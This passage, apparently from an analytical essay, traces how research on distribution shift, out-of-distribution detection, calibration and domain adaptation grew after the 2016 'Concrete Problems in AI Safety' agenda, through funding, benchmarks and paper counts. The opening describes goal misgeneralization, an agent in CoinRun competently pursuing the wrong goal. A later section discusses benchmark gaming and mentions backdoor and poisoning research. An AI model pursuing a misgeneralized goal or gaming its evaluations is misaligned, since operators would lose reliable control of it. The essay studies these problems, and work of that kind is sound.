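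Detectors can also miss the change that matters most. In the game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin that always lies at the right-hand wall during training. The agent may learn to run to the wall instead, and nobody can tell until the coin is somewhere else. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Tu Trinh, Benjamin Plaut and co-authors tested in 2024 whether such an agent could use out-of-distribution detectors to decide when to ask for help. Sophisticated detectors were ineffective, and a simple rule that made the agent ask for help after a long time on an unsolved level worked better. This is probably because moving the coin hardly changes the image, while an agent stuck at the wall makes no progress. The rule responds to poor performance, which is what a system was supposed to notice in the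 2016 paper. But the agent asks for help only after it has been failing for a while, which is too late if the first mistake does irreversible damage.

### Acting after an alarm

Thomas Dietterich, who later co-wrote the ImageNet-C paper, worked on both the alarm and the response with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, describes how his team set an alarm threshold without labelled examples of unknown objects, a result from 2018. The team needed labelled examples of known objects, an unlabelled sample from the world, and an estimate $\alpha$ of the share of unknown objects in that sample. If a share $k$ of the known objects and a share $q$ of the mixed sample score above the threshold, the detection rate for unknown objects is

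$$\frac{q-(1-\alpha)k}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, $k$ is 5% and $q$ is 14.4%. Known objects account for 4.5 of the 14.4 points. The other 9.9 come from unknown objects, so the detector catches 99% of the unknown objects. If the true share of unknown objects is lower than the estimate, the calculation understates the detection rate, which leads to a more cautious threshold. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, and in this example the system would also react to one in twenty known objects.

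Choosing how to react is harder, and Dietterich saw no universal solution. His general advice was to remove energy from the system, as when a self-driving car slows down and pulls over, but he pointed out that if the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, braking may cause a collision with the car behind.

To test whether an agent responds safely, somebody has to decide what would have been safe in each case. Somebody may also have to answer when the agent asks for help. Trinh and co-authors used a second agent as the helper, which they had trained on the test levels. Using people would be more realistic, but the Center for AI Safety advises against benchmarks that need human judgment during scoring, because human judgment is expensive and academics need ethical approval to use it.

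Some work avoids these costs. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved in 2025 that, under their assumptions, an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help, and needs that help less and less often. In the same year, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and co-authors told agents based on language models that they could quit a task, and should do so if they could not rule out harm. Safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The change took a few lines of instructions, so technical difficulty alone cannot explain why there was so little earlier work.

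### The speech system proposed in 2016

No published system appears to do everything that the 2016 paper asked of its well-calibrated speech recogniser, although researchers have built parts of it.

The closest match is a system described in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025), by Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues at the software company Sprinklr. Whisper is a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. The team copied it and replaced the copy's last layer, so that the copy takes a finished transcript and estimates the probability that each word is right. They trained the copy on about 1,700 hours of speech from one public collection and tested it on eight others. The original Whisper still produces the transcripts, so transcription accuracy does not drop.

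On Chime6, where Whisper gets about a quarter of the words wrong, the AUROC for telling right words from wrong ones rose from 69.4% with Whisper's own probabilities to 89.8%. On VoxPopuli it rose only from 73.6% to 77.3%. These figures show that the confidences got better at ranking right words above wrong ones, but not that they are well calibrated on new recordings, which was the 2016 requirement. Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted the confidences before computing the one measure that depends on their actual values.

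Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured calibration directly. A smaller version of Whisper was reasonably well calibrated on clean and moderately noisy speech, although nobody had trained it for that. Overconfidence returned when the noise had between 3 and 63 times as much power as the speech. At those noise levels, 11.1% of the units of text that Whisper produced were wrong and had a confidence above 70%.

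Their remedy trains a small network to detect probable overconfidence and lowers confidence only in those cases. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.6 to 3.6 percentage points. But the network was trained on speech with the same artificial noise as the test, so the result does not show how well the remedy would work with an unfamiliar kind of noise. The remedy also barely improved how well confidence scores separated right words from wrong ones. Nine years after the 2016 proposal, Huo and colleagues still described calibration under noise as "largely unexplored" for modern recognisers.

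Another goal in the 2016 paper was a single method that could estimate performance on many kinds of task. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) is an attempt at this. It applies one statistical method both to data from unseen hospitals and countries and to the word error rate of a recogniser trained on American speech and tested on Yoruba-accented English.

The speech experiment also fits poorly with the explanation that problems drew more papers when they were easy to test. Noisy recordings were public well before 2016, and calibration has standard measures. But the experiment lacked a group of researchers who all reported the same metric on the same recordings.

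### Harder, less useful or badly defined

The neglected parts may be harder, but difficulty seems to deter researchers less when they can report a small gain on a familiar test. Estimating error from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption, as the example of the swapped digits shows. Domain adaptation has the same limitation, yet researchers studied it intensively. Researchers also keep publishing new detectors, although detection of new classes that resemble known ones has improved little on ImageNet since the 2016 baseline.

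Industry may also have little use for some of this work. A company that wants to know how well its model works in a new hospital can label 400 cases and estimate the accuracy to within about five percentage points, which is usually easier than defending the assumptions behind a label-free estimate. This explanation works less well for speech, where confidence scores are clearly useful for finding errors and a company paid for some of the research. Carmakers and robot builders also need safe responses to alarms, but they can develop them for one machine and never publish them.

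A third possible explanation is that the neglected questions are badly defined. Dietterich's snow example supports this, since no general rule says what a car should do about an unfamiliar object. But "unfamiliar" was also vague until Hendrycks and Gimpel replaced it with "from another dataset". That substitute made the problem easy to study, but it also introduced the faults that later critics found in detection tests. A vague question may therefore stay neglected only until somebody offers a convenient substitute, so this explanation is hard to separate from the one about tests being easy to run.

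The size of the existing fields also matters. Computer vision is the largest branch of machine learning, so a problem that researchers can study with photographs starts with far more people who might work on it than one about agents or speech.

The new benchmarks offer a way to compare these explanations. If the lack of a shared test held back error estimation, papers on it should multiply after October 2025, and most should use the datasets and score of *ODP-Bench*. Checking this would require a comparison with a similar task that has no new benchmark, because interest in all kinds of AI testing is growing. If difficulty was the obstacle, more papers may appear, but the scores should barely improve. If companies see no use for the work, interviews and patents should show few private tools for it. If the question is badly defined, rival benchmarks should favour different methods.

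Popular subjects attract benchmark builders, so the order of events also matters. Bendale and Boult had published OpenMax before the 2016 baseline, and domain adaptation had a large literature before WILDS. On present evidence, shared tests that were easy to run explain why researchers studied detection mostly with photographs and with labels based on where the data came from. They explain the neglect of the other parts less well, since data for two of them were available all along.

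### Grants and workshops

People concerned with AI safety funded work on this subject before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. Elon Musk was the main donor, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

Percy Liang of Stanford, later an author of WILDS, was to receive $255,160. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reproduces the project summary, which is much like the later agenda. The problem, according to the summary, is that systems "happily continue to predict" on inputs far outside their scope. Liang proposed to train models for a whole family of possible test distributions, detect failures while a system is running, and trigger a fallback. The project produced Steinhardt and Liang's paper on estimating error without labels, and a system that turns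 questions into database queries and, under certain assumptions, either answers correctly or declines to answer.

Dietterich's $200,000 grant paid for the rebuilt anomaly benchmarks from Oregon State. His team also planned agents that would act cautiously and ask people for help. According to Kumar, by September 2016 the team had tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on images from the computer game NetHack, and found that it confidently assigned them to CIFAR-10 classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel published the same kind of test a month later, in a form that others could reuse. In Kumar's account, Dietterich is the only connection between the grant and ImageNet-C.

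These grants covered both popular and neglected parts of the problem. Both researchers proposed work on what a system should do after an alarm, yet that subject still drew few papers. Funding alone evidently did not determine which parts grew, though this evidence comes from only two grants, worth about 7% of the programme.

Larger sums followed. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records $1,337,600 for Liang and three graduate students to research AI safety and alignment from July 2017 to July 2021. Open Philanthropy also helped to fund the work on group DRO and WILDS, which was done in those years. This is the clearest case of AI safety funding supporting a major distribution shift benchmark.

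Other funders supported this work for other reasons. Dietterich's university page, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, lists anomaly detection grants from the US military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and a gift from Huawei, alongside funding from the Future of Life Institute. Hendrycks had fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. *ODP-Bench* had support from China's national science foundation, a Beijing city programme and a joint fund of Tsinghua University and Toyota.

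Workshops brought some of these groups together. The Future of Life Institute's safety grants had funded 15 of them, according to its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). Liang and Dietterich both listed "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", an event held at the ICML conference in June 2016, the month "Concrete Problems" appeared. Its topics included domain adaptation, attacks on classifiers, and reinforcement learning that accounts for risk. In 2019, ICML began a series of workshops on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning, and in 2021 NeurIPS began one on distribution shifts. By then, researchers had regular venues for these subjects and did not have to present their work as AI safety.

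### Benchmarks as a strategy

By 2021 some safety researchers were deliberately using benchmarks to attract other researchers. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues returned to several parts of the problem that had been neglected since 2016. They asked for new tests with extreme events, changes that are difficult even for people, and environments that an agent's own actions alter. They wanted robustness research to move beyond classification, and detectors to help people judge whether an anomaly is dangerous or trivial. They also considered calibration harder on unfamiliar data than on ordinary test data.

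The paper was meant for ordinary machine learning researchers. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that more than a third of the field should work on safety problems, and that a research community had to be able to grow gradually around those problems. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that the paper left out a full discussion of existential risk because many academics would not have been receptive to it. Motives are therefore hard to infer from published papers, since concern about such risks may have motivated a technical paper that does not mention them.

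The Center for AI Safety wrote that anyone who wants to "popularize new subfields" must define the metrics. It later offered up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas, as a comment on the essay *Race to the Top* noted. Hendrycks had good reason to be confident in this strategy, since he had helped create both the softmax baseline and ImageNet-C. But successful benchmarks are easier to remember than unused ones, and a fair test of the strategy would have to count both. The Center's statement also dates from 2022, so it cannot show that Hendrycks was following such a plan in 2016.

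Benchmarks can lead researchers to pursue scores instead of safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, though in a passage about the goals of AI systems. This has already happened in detection research, where some methods were tuned on the same images used to test them. The stakes have grown as benchmarks have become central to safety work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes them as the most common response to the risks of AI.

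The Center for AI Safety accepts that people can game any benchmark. It relies on reviewers to notice, on good research to set an example, and on new benchmarks to cover what the old ones missed. ImageNet's history gives some support to this position. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade despite intense competition. The stable ranking of networks on ImageNetV2 is good evidence of those improvements.

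That defence works better for accuracy than for detection. A network that classifies more WILDS images correctly does more of what its users want, but a detector with a higher AUROC may only be better at telling datasets apart. Researchers can therefore compete honestly on AUROC and still move away from the 2016 goal. Testing on new images from another dataset would not reveal the problem, because it would measure the same ability.

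## How much of the growth came from fields that already existed

Research on distribution shift grew quickly after June 2016, but so did most of machine learning. To credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with part of that growth, a historian would need:

- a count of papers on the subject, made in the same way for every year;
- the trend before 2016, since a field that was already growing fast may simply have continued;
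- a correction for the growth of AI research as a whole;
- a traceable link between the agenda and the later papers, such as a citation or a grant.

Suppose a subject had 100 papers in 2012, 200 in 2016 and 400 in 2020. The number doubled in the four years after the agenda, just as it had in the four years before. If AI research as a whole also doubled between 2016 and 2020, the subject's share of it did not change.

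No published count of distribution shift papers appears to meet all four conditions. Several counts of AI safety papers meet one or two, and they differ widely on whether distribution shift is part of safety.

### The Georgetown study of safety research

For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a map that groups scientific papers into clusters based on citations between them. They drew up keywords for robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (inferring from people what a system should aim for). In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. They read the titles and abstracts of a sample of papers and kept the eight clusters in which most of the sample was relevant.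 These eight clusters held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of all AI research. Three were about robustness.

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verification, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

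The three clusters had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and took off around 2017. This timing is consistent with an effect of the agenda published in June 2016, but 72% of the 6,154 papers are in the cluster on adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model), a line of research that began before the agenda. The two most cited papers in the three clusters, which Toner and Acharya date to 2014 and 2015, were among those that introduced the idea.

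The clusters also provide very little information about distribution shift. Toner and Acharya's definition of robustness includes models used in a different setting from the one they were trained for, but they left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use the term across many areas of machine learning. Their robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "graceful degradation". A cluster on domain adaptation or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could pass the first filter only if at least one in twenty of its papers used a keyword from the list.

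The term "distributional shift" creates a problem for any keyword count. Including it brings in research that would have existed without a safety agenda, such as work on adapting a spam filter to a new user, but excluding it omits the subject of the count. Keywords can identify a paper's topic but not why its authors chose it, and people study distribution shift for many reasons.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was in a cluster of 1,268 papers and books about the future of AI, not in any of the three robustness clusters. Only Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had more citations in that cluster. This suggests that the agenda's citation links to philosophers and forecasters were stronger than its links to robustness researchers. The evidence is weak, though, because a paper that several fields cite can appear in only one cluster.

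### Safety articles and the growth of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the same Georgetown center, counts individual articles instead of clusters. It trained a machine learning model to recognise articles that fit a very broad definition of AI safety. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, about 30,000 such articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, and research on safety grew by 315% over that period. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives a growth of 121% for AI research as a whole, so safety's share of AI research grew by a factor of

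$$\frac{1+3.15}{1+1.21}=\frac{4.15}{2.21}\approx 1.9 .$$

For every 1,000 safety articles in 2017, there were 4,150 in 2022. If safety had only kept pace with AI research, there would have been 2,210. The growth of AI research as a whole therefore accounts for about 38% of the increase, and the other 62% is growth beyond that. Computer vision, the source of most distribution shift benchmarks, also grew by 121%, so a comparison with vision alone gives the same result.

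ETO lists OOD detection among the notable clusters of safety research, along with data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. The near doubling covers a mixture of subjects, and ETO gives no separate growth figure for OOD detection, which could have grown much faster or much more slowly than research on fairness or explanations. The series also begins in 2017, so it cannot show whether growth sped up after the agenda.

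ETO has updated its figures twice. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%, but says safety was still about 2% of AI research. ETO warns that the model sometimes labels unrelated articles as safety research, and that all the figures are estimates. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

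These releases do not form one continuous series. American authors had 40% of the articles in the first release, 30% in the second and 21% in the third, or roughly 12,000, 13,500 and 11,800 articles. Moving the period forward by a year should have raised the third count, because American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. The count fell instead, so the underlying data or the classification probably changed between releases. A graph joining the three releases would partly show those changes.

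### A definition that leaves distribution shift out

In 2026 a team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract, and put 2,328 in the class for AI safety. The share of papers in that class rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, excluding that year's NeurIPS).

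The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. The largest were interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), and adversarial robustness (298). None of the 17 is for distribution shift or OOD detection.

Of the four classes, the safety class is for misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models, and another is for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. By these definitions, most papers on OOD detection fit the reliability class best, while a new method for domain adaptation could easily count as general capabilities. Some detection papers may be among the 53 safety papers on monitoring. But the safety class has only 114 papers from 2019 to 2022, when the main benchmarks appeared, so it can include few of them, and adversarial robustness was its largest subdomain for most of that time. ImageNet-C and Outlier Exposure both appeared at ICLR in 2019,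 a year with only nine safety papers across all three conferences.

OOD detection is therefore a notable part of safety research in ETO's count but has no category of its own in the conference count. The difference in definitions also affects the measured growth. Safety's share at the conferences grew about 25-fold in seven years, with an especially large jump between 2023 and 2024, long after the softmax baseline and WILDS. This growth is poor evidence about distribution shift because the largest safety subdomains in the conference count cover other topics.

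### Counts for the older fields

Counts of safety papers cannot show the trend before 2016, so the evidence has to come from fields that already existed. The most useful figures are for transfer learning, the broad subject that includes domain adaptation. *Research Frontiers in Transfer Learning* (2019) reports 1,289 articles over ten years in Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings. It fitted an exponential curve to the growth, with a coefficient of determination of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), and projected that the number of articles would double in three years.

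Doubling in three years means growing by about 26% a year. ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022 imply growth of about 17% a year for AI research and 33% for safety research. The databases and periods differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but transfer learning seems to have been growing quickly without help from a safety agenda.

A sharp acceleration in 2016 would have made a single curve fit the data less well. The fit could still hide a moderate acceleration, because there are only about ten yearly figures and the large recent ones can dominate. Transfer learning also includes much work that has little to do with distribution shift, such as reusing an ImageNet network to save training time on a new task.

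Figures for domain adaptation alone are harder to find. A map of science from about 2017 by KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, has a cluster of 488 papers on domain adaptation, transfer learning and multi-task learning. Of these, 73 have "domain adaptation" as an author keyword. That is only 41% of the papers in the whole map with that keyword, so counting this cluster would miss most of the subject. Counting the keyword across the map would give about 180 papers, which is certainly too few, because many conference papers list no keywords.

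*Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) counts papers in Google Scholar and the medical database PubMed with "domain adaptation" or a similar phrase in the title. This is a more direct measure, but it covers 2016 to 2023, so it starts in the year of the agenda and includes no earlier trend for comparison.

A yearly count of anomaly detection papers from before 2016 exists for one small topic, unusual behaviour in business processes, such as a payment made before anyone has approved it. *Anomaly Detection in Business Process Runtime Behavior* (2017) found two or three papers a year from 2010 to 2014, five in 2015 and ten in 2016. The rise began before the agenda, and researchers had probably started most of the 2016 papers before June. But the numbers are so small that five more papers were enough to double the total.

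*Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023) collected 56 general surveys of the field published over about 20 years. Some early surveys appeared in 2003, so the field was large enough to need them well before the agenda. But the study counts surveys rather than the research they cover, so it cannot show how fast the field was growing in any year. Thirteen of the 56 surveys also contained plagiarism, so not all of them were new work.

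More recent counts show growth but start too late to compare the years before and after 2016. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) reports that publications on its topic, which involves several measurements recorded over time, have increased every year since 2019. Its search found 898 documents from 2019 to 2024, but many were about other topics, such as forecasting.

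Of these fields, OOD detection has the largest publication count and the shortest history. *GradPCA* (2025), a paper about a new detector, reports that more than 15,000 publications since 2021 mention OOD detection by name, but a publication can mention it in passing without contributing to it. Even a careful search finds many irrelevant papers. When Olteanu and colleagues searched for surveys and reviews of outliers and anomalies, 184 of the 492 papers they found (37%) had a different main subject.

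An earlier starting date would not solve the problem for OOD detection either. If the softmax baseline paper coined the term, as Salehi and colleagues wrote, a search for the term will find almost nothing before October 2016. Bendale and Boult studied nearly the same problem in their 2015 OpenMax paper, under the name "open set". The count would therefore rise after 2016 even if the amount of research had stayed the same.

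Terms have changed within the older fields too. Olteanu and colleagues counted about 3,300 uses of "outliers" and 47 of "anomaly" in a standard older textbook, while some recent surveys use "anomaly" more often. Part of the growth in search results for "anomaly detection" would therefore come from a change in vocabulary.

Counting citations instead of names would avoid this problem. A researcher could take influential older works, such as the 2009 survey of anomaly detection and the 2010 theory of domain adaptation, and count the papers that cite them each year from 2011 onwards. Dividing each count by that year's number of AI papers would correct for the growth of the field. The researcher could also count how many of the citing papers cite the agenda or the softmax baseline. This method would still miss papers that address the problem without citing the older literature, including the softmax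 baseline paper itself.

### Which papers cite the agenda

Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* cites the agenda twice in its opening paragraph. The first citation, alongside a 2015 paper on adversarial examples, supports the observation that classifiers often fail silently. The second supports a statement that estimating when a model is wrong is "of great concern to AI Safety", which clearly links the agenda to the reason for doing the research.

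Hendrycks and Gimpel cite no work on anomaly, novelty or open-set detection. They do cite papers on confidence measures for speech recognition from 1997 and 2010, and a 2015 paper on calibration in language processing. They seem to have approached the problem from research on confidence, and they called the two detection tasks "underexplored". That was fair for deep image classifiers but not for detection in general.

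Liang and colleagues also cited the agenda in the introduction to their 2017 paper on the ODIN detector. They wrote that it was "well documented" that classifiers should be aware of uncertainty on new kinds of input, citing only the agenda. The agenda supported this point with examples but no measurements, so the citation looks more like an acknowledgement of a well-known paper than a sign that it shaped the method. Unlike Hendrycks and Gimpel, Liang and colleagues also cited the older field, including Chow's 1970 paper and Pimentel's 2014 review of novelty detection. They said the older methods work on data with few dimensions but are unreliable for images.

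Hendrycks cited the agenda in 2016, but he and Dietterich did not cite it in their ImageNet-C paper. They did thank the Future of Life Institute for a grant that supported the research, so the benchmark has a direct link to AI safety that a citation count would miss.

The introduction to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* gives examples of self-driving cars that struggle with changes in light and weather, and medical models that fail at a new hospital. The paper traces domain generalization to work from 2011 and 2013. Koh and colleagues, who built WILDS, called distribution shift a "longstanding" problem and cited a 2006 paper and the 2009 book on dataset shift. Neither introduction cites the agenda.

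| Paper | Does it cite the 2016 agenda? | Earlier research it builds on | Link to safety funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, 2016 | Twice in the first paragraph | Confidence in speech and text | None mentioned |
| ODIN, 2017 | Once, in the introduction | Softmax baseline, novelty detection | None (US National Science Foundation) |
| ImageNet-C, 2019 | No | Noisy speech, fragile image networks | Future of Life Institute |
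| DomainBed, 2020 | Not in the introduction | Domain generalization | None mentioned |
| WILDS, 2020 | Not in the introduction | Dataset shift, domain adaptation | Open Philanthropy |

The two detection papers cite the agenda prominently, and the three papers on generalization do not. Five well-known papers are too few for a statistical conclusion, and a missing citation does not prove that the authors were unaware of the agenda. Percy Liang, for example, co-wrote WILDS and had written a companion paper to the agenda with Jacob Steinhardt. But the pattern makes sense, because researchers on generalization already had a name for their subject, a theory and earlier methods to cite. Hendrycks and Gimpel were proposing a task they considered new, so they had to explain why it mattered, and the agenda offered a reason.

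Citations and funding also measure different kinds of influence. In the table, the detection papers cite the agenda, two of the three generalization papers acknowledge safety funding, and no paper does both. A study that used only one measure would miss the papers identified by the other.

### Did the agenda start the growth?

The case that the agenda caused growth is strongest for OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel published the softmax baseline four months after the agenda, which they used to justify the task. Researchers then compared their own detectors with the baseline for a decade. Many of them may never have read the agenda, but their work builds on a paper it helped to motivate.

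The field might have developed even without the agenda. Bendale and Boult ran a similar test in 2015, and Dietterich's team had run one by September 2016. With three groups doing such experiments within a year, somebody would probably have established a standard test before long. The agenda may have influenced who did so and when, and perhaps why the task was described as a safety problem.

The case that AI safety work started research on generalization under distribution shift is weak. Domain adaptation had a theory by 2006, domain generalization had its name by 2013, and the growth of transfer learning shows no obvious break in 2016. Safety funders helped pay for ImageNet-C and WILDS, and the field might have had poorer benchmarks without them, but the subject already existed.

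The influence of safety organisations should be easiest to see in safety research in the narrow sense. In the 2026 classification of conference papers, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had known links to such organisations or their funders, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026. The search probably missed some links, since it covered only the first page and the acknowledgements. Even so, most of the growth came from researchers without a known link. If that is true of interpretability and alignment training, it is likely to be at least as true of distribution shift, where the outside fields were already much larger.

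### Did researchers rename existing work?

Some of the apparent growth certainly comes from new names for existing work. The softmax baseline uses the same quantity as Chow's reject rule, and Yang and colleagues consider OOD detection and open-set recognition to be the same problem for ordinary classification. But Hendrycks and Gimpel's reference list suggests that they arrived at a similar problem independently, which is closer to rediscovery than to renaming an older detection method.

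Renaming is easier to see in later reviews. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, mostly from peer-reviewed journals and conferences, sorted them by the risk they address, and listed influential examples. One example for distributions that change over time is domain-adversarial training, a method that Ganin and Lempitsky published in 2014 without presenting it as safety research. The examples for noise and outliers, the largest group, are the softmax baseline and ImageNet-C.

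Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", which could also match work from older fields. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate outliers, and researchers in domain adaptation "align" the features of two domains. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then excluded papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI, but this left room for judgement. They wanted to show that AI safety continues older work on reliable technology and is about much more than existential risk, not to measure the influence of the 2016 agenda, so a broad definition is reasonable.

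Using the same definition to measure growth would exaggerate the effect of the agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that safety publications have increased since 2016, but "Concrete Problems" was one of the 11 papers they used as starting points to search for related work. Papers that cite it can only date from 2016 or later, so this part of the search favours recent years. The bias should be small, since this part produced 117 candidates, compared with 2,666 from the databases.

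Renaming explains much of the disagreement about how large safety research is, but it cannot explain the growth in the total amount of research. Work on "anomaly detection" kept growing under that name even as some researchers adopted the term "OOD detection". *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* (2021) found 128 studies between 2017 and early 2020 that used a single technique, in which one network makes artificial examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The number of studies rose each year.

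### Did deep learning in cars and medicine drive both?

The remaining explanation is that deep learning became good enough to use outside the laboratory, and its users then found that it failed on unfamiliar data. This would have increased research on distribution shift even without an agenda. It would also help explain the agenda, since Amodei had seen the problem in a speech recogniser that a company was building for real users.

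The benchmarks offer good evidence that some of the growth came from existing fields. The datasets in WILDS came largely from specialists in medicine, ecology, biology and other subjects who had collected the data for their own work. According to Koh and colleagues, these specialists often had to deal with distribution shift to make progress in their applications. They could discover the problem without reading AI safety research, for example when a tumour detector failed at another hospital.

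The 128 studies of generative adversarial networks in anomaly detection appeared in 108 different journals, conferences and workshops, and the main venues included meetings on biomedical imaging and signal processing. This spread across disciplines also suggests that no single influential agenda produced the work. The networks date from 2014, and one of their first uses in anomaly detection, in 2017, was on medical images.

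Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also attribute part of the growth since 2016 to the development and use of deep learning, but they state this as an assumption, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. A test could compare medical imaging, where hospitals were starting to use neural networks, with a field that had few practical users. If use drove the research, distribution shift should have taken up a growing share of papers in medical imaging but not in the other field. Speech recognition would be a good check on the timing, because companies were selling it well before 2016 and its researchers were already sharing sets of noisy recordings in 2000.

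Mentioning cars and hospitals in an introduction is weaker evidence of a paper's link to those fields than using a dataset from a hospital. Authors often name an important application to make a technical paper more appealing, just as they may cite a well-known agenda. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* mentions both industries in its opening, but none of its seven datasets is medical or automotive. They include coloured digits, cartoons and household objects.

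Practical use also doesn't explain the form that detection research took. Researchers tested whether a classifier could tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, which no carmaker or hospital needs. If the demand had come mainly from medicine, the standard test would more likely have used scans from a new machine or patients with an unfamiliar disease. Researchers compared ordinary image collections because Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown how to do it with public data. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a hypothetical medical error and AI safety concerns as their reasons for the work.
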